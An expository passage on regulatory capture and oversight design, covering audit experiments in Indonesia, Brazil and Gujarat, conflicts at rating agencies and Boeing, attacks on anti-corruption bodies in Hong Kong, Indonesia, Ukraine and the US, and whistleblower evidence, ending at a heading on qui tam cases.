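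People who leave the lobbying register may still lobby. *Shadow Lobbyists* (2023) examined former congressional officials who joined US lobbying firms without registering. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when these officials joined, about as much as when a typical registered lobbyist did. The law requires people to register only if they spend at least 20% of their time lobbying. People below that threshold are unlikely to bring in as much business as full lobbyists, so some of the unregistered officials are probably breaking the law.

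British ministers publish lists of their meetings, which should reveal contacts even with lobbyists who haven't registered. *Opaque* (McKay and Wozniak, 2020) compared more than 72,000 of these meetings with the UK's lobbying register and found major discrepancies. The lists were also vague, late and scattered across many websites. Someone trying to find out which companies had lobbied on a particular rule would have to do a lot of work and might still not know what the meetings were about.

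### Who has to hold the power to punish?

Transparency can still work when an overseer is tempted, provided someone else supplies the facts. In Uganda, the government knew what it had sent and the head teacher knew what had arrived, so a district official could not easily hide the difference. The public lacks that protection when it has to rely on figures from the firm or from a regulator the firm has captured. Retaliation is a more serious problem, because publication does not protect strict officials and may identify them to the industry. Transparency is weakest against displacement, because a disclosure rule has to define what counts as lobbying or a meeting, and anything just outside the definition stays private.

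The choice of who punishes is therefore very important. Whoever punishes needs the power to impose a serious penalty, a reason to use it, and independence from the industry. Brazilian voters met these conditions reasonably well, with help from rival candidates who wanted the mayor's job. In Vietnam, the power to punish belonged to the leaders the delegates were supposed to question.

Courts are an obvious check on technical regulation because judges don't depend on the industry for their next appointment, as an agency's staff may, but they can act only when someone sues. Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 air pollution rules. Groups without the money to follow a complicated rule are also unlikely to have the money to challenge it.

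Her 2010 article proposes that courts defer less to an agency when only one side took a serious part in making the rule. Agencies would then have a reason to look for opponents of the industry's position. If none came forward, the government could appoint an advocate to represent the missing side. The advocate would have the time and expertise to work through the record, but the industry could try to capture the advocate too.

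## Do audits work, and who should choose and pay the auditor?

Audits can greatly raise *p*, the chance of discovery, because auditors look for evidence themselves instead of relying on a firm or an official to publish the right facts. But how tempted auditors are to overlook wrongdoing depends largely on who chooses and pays them. A state auditor on a government salary has little to gain from pleasing the official under audit, while a private auditor has much more to gain if the firm under audit can decide whether to rehire them.

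### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested state audits on road projects in 608 villages on Java. Each village was surfacing a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The typical grant was about $8,800, more than an average village's annual budget. Officials could steal from it by inflating suppliers' receipts or charging the project for work villagers had done for free.

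The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. After villages had won the money but before they started building, Olken told a randomly chosen group of them that the agency would definitely audit them. To measure theft, engineers later dug samples out of each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken also built several test roads without theft to learn how much material normally goes missing during construction. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent.

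The threat of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 20%. A fifth of the money still went missing when officials knew that auditors were coming, probably because discovery seldom led to punishment (a low *q*). Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved a crime, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main penalty was embarrassment, since the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Officials in these villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests some displacement.

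Olken tested community monitoring in the same villages. He sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials had to account for the money, and in some villages he added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average fall in missing spending was small and statistically insignificant. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because village officials could otherwise steer them to their own supporters. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check. They had no effect on missing materials, which accounted for about three-quarters of spending. A villager who checked the gravel would have done so mostly for other people's benefit. Most technical regulation probably has the same problem, since the benefits of checking it are spread over millions of people.

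### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal audits affected elections, as the previous section described, and also changed how mayors behaved afterwards. By February 2015 the comptroller's office had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. To protect its auditors from temptation, it hired them through a competitive exam, paid them high salaries and had them work in teams of 10 to 15. The central office randomly selected the projects they would inspect, and they could not add others without its approval.

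Because the lottery chose some municipalities more than once, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare municipalities on their first audit with those that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the second group. Both groups knew that the lottery might choose them, so the 8% is the lasting effect of one past audit, and the effect of having an audit program at all is probably larger. Avis and colleagues cite an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the comptroller's office raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points for 120 municipalities, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

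U4 summarizes a more dramatic result from Fonseca and Izumi (2025), in which mayors who learned they had a high chance of an audit accumulated 46% less wealth than mayors with a lower chance. But the mayors reported their own wealth, and a mayor who expects an audit has a good reason to report less of it.

Avis and colleagues estimate that the threat of legal action accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, with less support for an effect through elections. They found that an audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. In their simulations, a 10% increase in the chance of an audit would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who could not run again immediately. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that audits can work on officials who, like most regulators, don't face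 an election.

The audits may also have reduced a kind of wrongdoing they did not cover, rather than displacing corruption into it. Brazilian politicians often give poor voters money, medicine or water in return for support. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2023), in *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?*, surveyed poor rural households in 40 municipalities in and around the country's northeast and found that audits reduced the share of people who received such gifts during campaign visits by 3 percentage points, or 51%. The researchers' best explanation is that audits lowered voters' opinion of politicians' honesty and made them less willing to sell their votes. The effect did not last long. Audits in the current mayoral term reduced requests for favors by 4.9 percentage points, but audits in earlier terms had little effect.

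Effects also faded in Puerto Rico, where the government audits municipalities regularly. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption where an audit came out before an election. These municipalities were no cleaner in later audits, even though their mayors won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues interpret this to mean that voters had picked politicians who respond to pressure but remain corruptible. An official who knows the audit schedule only has to behave well when an audit is due. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors, by contrast, could not predict when auditors would come.

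### Gujarat's factories and their auditors

Officials in Indonesia, Brazil and Puerto Rico had no say in who audited them, but firms usually do. The experiment that comes closest to testing capture of an overseer took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

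*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all described the audits as unreliable, even though the scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could check the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed a false report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the tests.

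Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of the factories stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool instead of letting the factory pay. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
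3. Engineers from independent colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, engineers also did backchecks at factories in the old system, which showed how badly that system worked. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from factory boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

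The backchecks also ruled out two other explanations for the cluster. Factories might have been controlling their pollution just enough to comply, or might have captured the standard itself and obtained a limit they could just meet. In either case, the true readings would also have clustered below the limit, and they did not.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The four changes reduced these false reports by about 80%. Even after the changes, auditors reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

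Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The old system's main problem was therefore that auditors responded to whoever controlled their income, not that too few auditors could do the job honestly.

### Did the factories pollute less?

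About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically differ from their average, and it lets researchers combine pollutants that have different units. One of these pollutants was organic waste in water, which inspectors measure by how much oxygen it uses up. At factories whose wastewater got no further treatment, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter, so a fall of 0.21 would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the entire legal limit of 30.

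This finding is less secure than the improvement in reporting. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was statistically insignificant. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system also account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

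The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved harsh penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a factory was over the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits raised *p* at every factory, but *q* was high only for the worst polluters. Weak follow-up may also explain why extra government inspections, tested in a parallel trial, did not significantly reduce pollution.

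### Which of the four changes mattered?

We can't tell from the trial which change mattered most, because factories got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak without the others. If the fee had gone up without backchecks, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. And random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for the tests.

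There is some evidence on individual parts of the package. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began. The researchers did not randomize that change, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at one factory under the old system also became more accurate at others under that system, presumably because they realized someone might be checking.

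The bonus was small. An auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit, or about $350, and a factory that faced closure could easily have offered more. The reform probably worked because most false reports came from two other pressures rather than from negotiated bribes. Factories could replace an auditor who didn't give them the readings they wanted, and nobody paid auditors enough to do the tests. The trial removed both pressures, which is the best reason to think its results carry over to lawful capture.

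The trial also left factories ways to avoid scrutiny. About 30% of factories in each group submitted no audit, and the dirtiest had the most to gain from staying out. Factories knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on those days and switch them off afterwards. Two years may also have been too short for new corrupt relationships to form. Duflo and colleagues mention that the backcheck engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

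### Did Gujarat keep the reform?

Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the trial, the regulator's leadership approved new audit rules in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. Under the rules, auditors are assigned at random and paid a predetermined fee, and academic experts recheck their work. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, describes the new requirements as part of what the researchers had tested. The researchers' report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), did not include pay for accuracy among its three recommendations.

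The reform seems worth keeping on cost grounds. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $1,300 per factory and brings about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though they call these numbers far from definitive. It is less clear how strictly Gujarat has applied the rules since 2015, or whether auditors are still as accurate as they were when a team of economists was monitoring them.

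### Ratings agencies, company auditors and Boeing

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Credit ratings are an important example. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and many countries' financial rules depend on these ratings. The borrower usually pays for the rating and can often choose between agencies.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that this biases ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are investments that bundle many debts together. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same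 companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment, but leniency toward particular clients was also the evidence against the patent examiners.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which borrowers had to pay for ratings up front. This made it harder for borrowers to withhold a fee because of a bad rating, but they could still take their next bond to a more generous agency.

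Company auditors have the same conflict of interest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, put the auditors of public companies under a new nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The act also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. These changes should raise *p* and *q* and give an auditor less to lose by annoying a client, but the company still hires and pays its auditor.

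Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat's experience suggests that this would not have been enough. Its old scheme limited how long an auditor could stay with one factory, but the factory could replace one lenient auditor with another. Random assignment would deal with that problem, although Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors might need assignments of more than a year to learn a company's books. They also consider whether auditors in a market with only a few large firms would protect their reputations without such a reform, and think recent American history suggests that auditors would not do so reliably without a regulator.

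Boeing has even more control over the people who check its aircraft than factories in Gujarat had over their auditors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorizes some Boeing employees to certify on its behalf that parts of a design meet safety rules. These employees know the aircraft better than the FAA's own staff can, but Boeing pays their salaries and influences their careers. They could lose their jobs for annoying a manager, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who annoyed a factory could lose one client. The arrangement drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Assigning checkers at random doesn't help much when nearly everyone who understands the design works for Boeing, so the FAA would have to rely more on rechecking the work, which requires enough expert engineers of its own.

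Rechecking is also harder in these industries than it was in Gujarat, where an engineer could take a second sample from the same pipe. A credit rating is a forecast, and the safety of a new design is partly a matter of judgment, so an error may become clear only after a default or a crash. The best substitute is probably a review of the same evidence by a second team with nothing to gain from the client, like the surveillance team in Griffin and Tang's study.

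### When is an auditor's report credible?

An auditor's report is credible when the auditor has more to lose by lying than by telling the truth. This requires that the audited firm have no control over who gets the job, this year or next. The fee should not depend on the result, and it has to cover the cost of the work. Outsiders can sometimes check whether the fee is high enough without seeing any reports, as they could in Gujarat from the price of an audit.

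Someone independent also has to repeat part of the work without warning, and auditors who get it wrong should lose income or future assignments. Whoever does these backchecks should not be competing with the auditors for clients. In Gujarat, the colleges that did them were not eligible to audit the factories in the trial.

The evidence that these conditions work as a package is strong, at least where what is being audited can be measured. The evidence for any one of them alone is much weaker, so a reformer who adopts only one should not expect Gujarat's results.

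Accurate reports help only if the regulator is willing to act on them. Gujarat's regulator was unusually willing. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories at least once. It also cooperated with the researchers, who assigned the auditors. A captured regulator could ignore the reports, or rig the assignments so that factories got lenient auditors again.

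## Can an oversight body stay independent under political attack?

An honest audit changes little if a minister can dismiss the official who would act on it, so reformers try to protect oversight bodies from the people they check. A body is independent in law if a statute or constitution bars interference with it, and independent in practice if it pursues cases against people who could hurt it.

Six legal features matter most:

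| Feature | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by someone the body does not investigate | A loyalist in charge | Politicians can threaten the appointee later |
| Fixed term | Replacement after every election | A government can wait, then leave the post empty |
| Removal only for cause | Dismissal over an unwelcome investigation | The courts may be slow or offer no remedy |
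| Guaranteed budget | Starving the body of money | A government can cut staff without cutting the budget |
| Own investigators | Dependence on police who may be suspects | Other agencies can harass or arrest them |
| Power to prosecute | A friendly prosecutor shelving the case | Judges may also be open to influence |

Having its own investigators helps an oversight body discover wrongdoing (*p*), and the power to prosecute helps it punish what it discovers (*q*). The other four features make it harder for politicians to lower *p* and *q* by replacing or threatening the people who do the work, or by cutting their funding.

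Good legal design does not appear to be enough to keep corruption low. Nonki Tadida (2023), in a study that U4 summarizes, found only a weak link between better institutional frameworks for national audit offices and lower perceived corruption. Even that link may not be causal, because a less corrupt government is probably more willing to set up a good audit office. The data also left out how audit offices work with the courts, which affects whether anyone acts on their findings. Individual cases are more useful for seeing what happens when an oversight body comes under attack.

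### Hong Kong: a commission with one protector

Hong Kong's police used to investigate corruption in their own ranks. In June 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent who could not explain his wealth, fled to Britain while under investigation. After a public outcry, the colonial governor, Murray MacLehose, set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption in February 1974. It had its own investigators, and its head reported directly to the governor. Godber was back in Hong Kong within a year and went to prison.

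The commission then pursued whole syndicates of corrupt police officers. In October 1977 thousands of officers protested, and some broke into the commission's offices and attacked staff. MacLehose needed the police to run the colony, so he announced an amnesty for most corruption committed before 1977. The commission gave up many old cases but kept its powers.

It also kept them after Hong Kong returned to Chinese rule in 1997. The city's new constitution, the Basic Law, guaranteed a commission that works independently but answers to the chief executive, who replaced the governor. In 2014, after a commission investigation, Rafael Hui, formerly the city's second-highest official, went to prison for taking secret payments from a property tycoon. The courts upheld his conviction although prosecutors had not tied all the money to a particular favor. The case is unusually relevant to capture,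 where there is often no specific favor to find.

A commission that reports to one powerful person is protected from everyone except that person. In 2016 the commission's acting head of operations lost that post while the commission was looking into a payment to the chief executive at the time. The commissioner said that the decision was his own and unrelated to the case, but outsiders had no good way to check this.

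### Indonesia: parliament rewrites the law

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) had stronger legal powers than Hong Kong's commission. A 2002 law let it tap phones without a court's permission and prosecute its own cases. It used these powers against ministers, governors and many members of parliament. In 2018 a court sentenced Setya Novanto, a former speaker of parliament, to 15 years in prison after the KPK prosecuted him.

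In September 2019 parliament amended the law to make the KPK part of the executive branch and turn its employees into civil servants. The amendment also created a supervisory board whose permission investigators needed for wiretaps, searches and seizures. Students protested in cities across the country. President Joko Widodo said he would consider an emergency regulation to cancel the changes, but he never issued one.

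Because of the change in employment status, KPK staff had to take a test of their loyalty to the nation to become civil servants. In 2021 the commission dismissed more than 50 who had failed, including some of its best-known investigators. That same year, the Constitutional Court removed the need for the board's permission but left most of the amendment in place.

Campbell and Danar (2025; summarized by U4) concluded from three linked Indonesian cases that elites had captured the reforms and weakened the institutions' independence. The KPK, Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, had its own investigators and prosecutors, but they did little to protect it once the politicians it investigated could change the law. Three cases from one country may not generalize.

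### Ukraine: nine days without independence

In Ukraine, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates high-level corruption and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) prosecutes it. In June 2025 Oleksiy Chernyshov, then a deputy prime minister, faced charges of bribery and abuse of office. The following month the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), which answers to the government, searched the premises of both bodies. On July 22 parliament voted by 263 to 13 to put them under the prosecutor general, a political appointee. According to OSW's *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research center, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law the same day and said it was needed to combat Russian infiltration.

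Protests began that evening in Ukraine's largest cities, the first anti-government demonstrations since Russia's full-scale invasion. The European Union warned that Ukraine could lose loans, and the International Monetary Fund said it might withhold $4.8 billion. On July 31 parliament reversed most of the changes by 331 votes to none. OSW reports that NABU and SAPO staff helped draft the new law. The prosecutor general can now take a case from NABU only if the war prevents the responsible body from working. The law also requires NABU officers to take polygraph tests, and it still allows some prosecutors to be appointed without open competition, though not for corruption cases.

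The two bodies then investigated people even closer to the president. In November 2025 they exposed an alleged $100 million scheme involving Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned that month and was charged in May 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *Ex-deputy prime minister charged in fourth corruption case in a row*). In the first half of 2026, NABU and SAPO named 107 new suspects and sent 106 people to trial, including four members of parliament, according to *107 suspects and UAH 1.18bn for state*, a summary by the news site Censor.net.

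In September 2026 an investigation into protection for scam call centers brought down the prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko. The July 2025 law would have put his office in charge of both bodies. Fakti.bg's *Corruption scandal in Ukraine* notes that Kravchenko has not been charged and that the main suspects in the Energoatom case deny wrongdoing. Still, it is hard to believe that the investigation into call centers would have gone ahead if he had controlled the two bodies.

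Restoring a body's legal independence doesn't protect its staff from another armed agency, and the attacks have continued in other forms. In 2025 the SBU arrested NABU employees, including a detective on the Energoatom case, over alleged links to Russia. A court later released the two detectives in custody and closed the case against them. NABU says a senior SBU official threatened to use a firearm during a search in November 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies probe possible SBU role in high-profile case*).

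### America's inspectors general

US inspectors general have much weaker protection, because the president can remove them for almost any reason. They audit programs and investigate misconduct from inside federal departments. A 1978 law requires them to be independent and bars department officials from blocking their investigations. Before removing one, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a specific explanation, so that Congress has time to object.

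On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the judge concluded that Trump had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. The notice rule had failed to ensure that Congress was warned, and a court order could not restore its chance to object before the firings.

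Some of the replacements came from the departments they now oversee. Cheryl Mason advised the secretary of veterans affairs before becoming that department's inspector general. According to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, she stopped issuing early public alerts after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff, and she removed sections on the loss of primary care doctors from a report. Mason told NOTUS that the alerts had little impact, that her office remained independent, and that she alone made the final decisions. In another case, the Department of Homeland Security delayed or refused its inspector general's requests for access to information more than 20 times in six months.

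The inspectors general are also producing less. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compared the six months to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. Offices in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. A 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of those six months and may explain part of the fall. But the three offices that lost the largest share of their staff (25% to 31%) also had the steepest falls in investigative reports (54% to 59%), which suggests that staffing mattered too. These counts do not capture any change in what inspectors general were willing to write.

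Congress has on average declined to cut these offices' funding since 2024, but they have still lost staff. The administration can reduce staff through layoffs and buyouts or by leaving posts empty, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Congress can more easily defend its direct control of money. The administration blocked funding for the council that coordinates inspectors general but backed down after Senate Republicans objected (Government Executive, 2026).

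### Trump v. Slaughter

Members of many US regulatory commissions had stronger protection from removal than inspectors general. Since *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for causes such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Court struck down that protection 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

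*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the majority read the Constitution as giving all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must be removable by the president at will. The Court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court as executive power, and most regulators do at least one of these. The decision directly covers only the FTC, but similar removal protections at dozens of other commissions probably won't survive.

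The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5 to 4 not to let Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continued. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get this treatment. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, so at least one major regulator has kept its protection.

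Presidential control could reduce capture in some cases. Protection from removal also shields commissioners whom an industry has won over, and a president elected to confront that industry can now replace them. But an industry that wins over the White House no longer has to persuade a majority of commissioners whose terms end at different times, and a rich industry with a lot at stake will probably find the White House easier to win over.

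Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be in office before a commission acts, or require votes from both parties' appointees. These rules would make it harder for a president to use a commission, but they would also make it harder for the commission to do anything, which suits an industry that mainly wants to avoid enforcement.

The next dispute is about ordinary staff. Two immigration judges fired in February 2025 are challenging the president's claim that he can ignore civil service protections for lower-ranking officials. In CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*, their lawyer says the government's argument could let the president fire every civil servant at will. If the courts accept it, the president will be able to fire an agency's investigators as easily as its head.

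### What saved the bodies that survived?

Hong Kong's commission survived in 1977 because the governor still wanted it. Ukraine's two bodies survived because voters and foreign lenders could both punish the government within days. Crowds also supported Indonesia's KPK, but its government did not depend on foreign money to fight a war. In the United States, a judge found that the president's firings violated the law but ordered no remedy, and Congress did not force him to reverse them.

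The bodies that survived seem to have had a protector that could act quickly and that the attackers could not control. Outside money is not always enough, since European funding conditions brought only incremental improvement in Hungary. Ukraine may have been easier because the demand was simply to repeal one law immediately. Ukraine also wanted to join the European Union, and *Ukraine has still not restored EU trust* reports that the EU commissioner for enlargement, Marta Kos, said ending the bodies' independence would have closed that path. The pressure was still working in 2026, when Zelensky appointed 16 anti-corruption judges after more than a year's delay, shortly before a deadline that put €250 million to €300 million of EU support at risk, according to Fakti.bg's *New corruption scandal in Kiev, Zelensky*.

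Legal independence still helped, because Ukraine's government could not quietly take over NABU's cases. It had to hold a vote in parliament, which gave people something to protest against. If a government can defeat a protection through vacancies or transfers, the public gets no such warning.

NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, said in November 2026 that public trust was the only thing protecting the bureau. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign* reports that he and SAPO's head believed their opponents were trying to destroy that trust through a coordinated media attack. Most regulators have much less public trust to protect them. The attacks on NABU and SAPO came from politicians and officials and threatened bodies that many citizens had heard of, but people are unlikely to protest when an industry weakens an obscure regulator through budget requests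 and friendly appointments.

### Capture from within

An overseer can also lose its independence without being attacked. US regulators station examiners full-time at the largest banks, which are hard to understand from outside. These examiners learn far more than visitors would, but working among the bank's staff every day makes cultural capture more likely. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. People he interviewed described excessive deference to banks, and one said they had seen capture set in within three weeks. These are opinions from one institution, so they are better evidence that staff worried about capture than of how much it changed their decisions. Evaluators who work inside AI developers could face the same pressure.

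One remedy is to rotate staff before relationships become too close. Klaus Abbink's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004) tested this in a laboratory experiment with players acting as firms and officials. Some kept the same partner, while others got a new one every round. Rotation reduced both bribes and the bad decisions they bought. A favor is riskier when the other side may never be able to return it. There is little evidence from real agencies. U4 found only one study of rotation published between 2021 and 2025, and its results were positive under limited conditions.

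Rotation works less well if the next person faces the same incentives, as Gujarat's auditors did. It also reduces expertise. If an examiner needs a year to understand a large bank, learning takes up a fifth of a five-year posting and half of a two-year one. A hostile boss can also use transfers as punishment. NOTUS reports that the Education Department's inspector general's office moved a senior investigations official to a technology job, which took away her law enforcement status and frightened other agents. Rotation on a schedule set in advance would make punitive transfers harder to disguise.

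Cooling-off periods are meant to make industry jobs less attractive to regulators. In 2002 the examiner in charge of supervising Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank. Two years later, after a Senate investigation into the bank's handling of suspicious accounts, Congress barred senior examiners, for one year after leaving government, from joining a bank they had recently supervised. They can still join a rival bank, which is a serious gap if bank examiners resemble patent examiners, who were lenient even toward firms that might have hired them but did not.

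The rise in enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission is still the best evidence that such restrictions help. A second year of restrictions would probably add little. Any ban also makes government work less attractive to people who expect to earn more later, and those may be the people who understand the industry best. Higher pay could make up for this, at a cost to taxpayers.

Another approach is to leave the expert in place but have someone else decide. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved toward this by putting a committee drawn from across its system in charge of supervising the largest banks. People who never work alongside a bank's staff are less likely to absorb its outlook, but they still depend on the resident examiners to tell them what is happening inside the bank.

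## Do whistleblowers get around a captured regulator?

A regulator that relies on a company for information often can't tell what the company has left out. Employees may know, because they come across the facts in their normal work. If the regulator ignores them, they can go to a prosecutor, a court or a newspaper. Whistleblowers can therefore raise *q*, the chance of punishment, as well as *p*, the chance of discovery, if they reach someone who can act without the regulator's help.

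### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case and sometimes disagreed with the popular account. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider the media called the whistleblower.

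Someone other than the company's board or management exposed the fraud in 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each and auditors 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job includes catching this kind of fraud, exposed 7%. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

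The 17% may be too low, since some journalists and short sellers probably got secret tips from employees. The figures also leave out undiscovered frauds. They don't show that anyone had captured the SEC, which may simply have lacked the information that employees had.

In the same study, half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. The first figure is imprecise because auditors exposed only about 16 of the frauds, but we would expect such a gap when a company can replace its auditor.

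Employees who blew the whistle fared worse. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many told reporters they would not do it again.

### Protection, anonymity and payment

Governments can encourage insiders to speak up in three ways. They can ban retaliation, offer a way to report anonymously, or pay for information.

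A ban on retaliation usually helps only after the employer has retaliated, and the employee may then spend years in court. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led employees to expose more frauds. Their data end in 2004, so they may have missed a slower effect.

A recent case shows how whistleblower protection can fail. In September 2020 Brook Jackson joined Ventavia, a company running three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking trial rules. About two weeks after she started, she contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day for not being a "good fit". Her retaliation claim failed. According to Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, the trial court found she had not adequately alleged that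 the law protected her actions or that Ventavia knew about them. The law she used protects efforts to stop false claims for government money, so it doesn't automatically cover an employee who complains about safety or bad data.

Anonymity can prevent retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found that the whistleblower had stayed unnamed in 45% of the cases that employees exposed. But an employer can often guess the source if only a few people knew the facts. Investigators also find it harder to ask an anonymous source for more evidence, and a court may need a witness.

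Paying whistleblowers can compensate them for losses that the other two methods fail to prevent. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute this gap to a federal law that rewards people who expose fraud against the US government, which pays for much of health care. The gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between industries, though they could not rule out every other explanation.

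### How a qui tam case works

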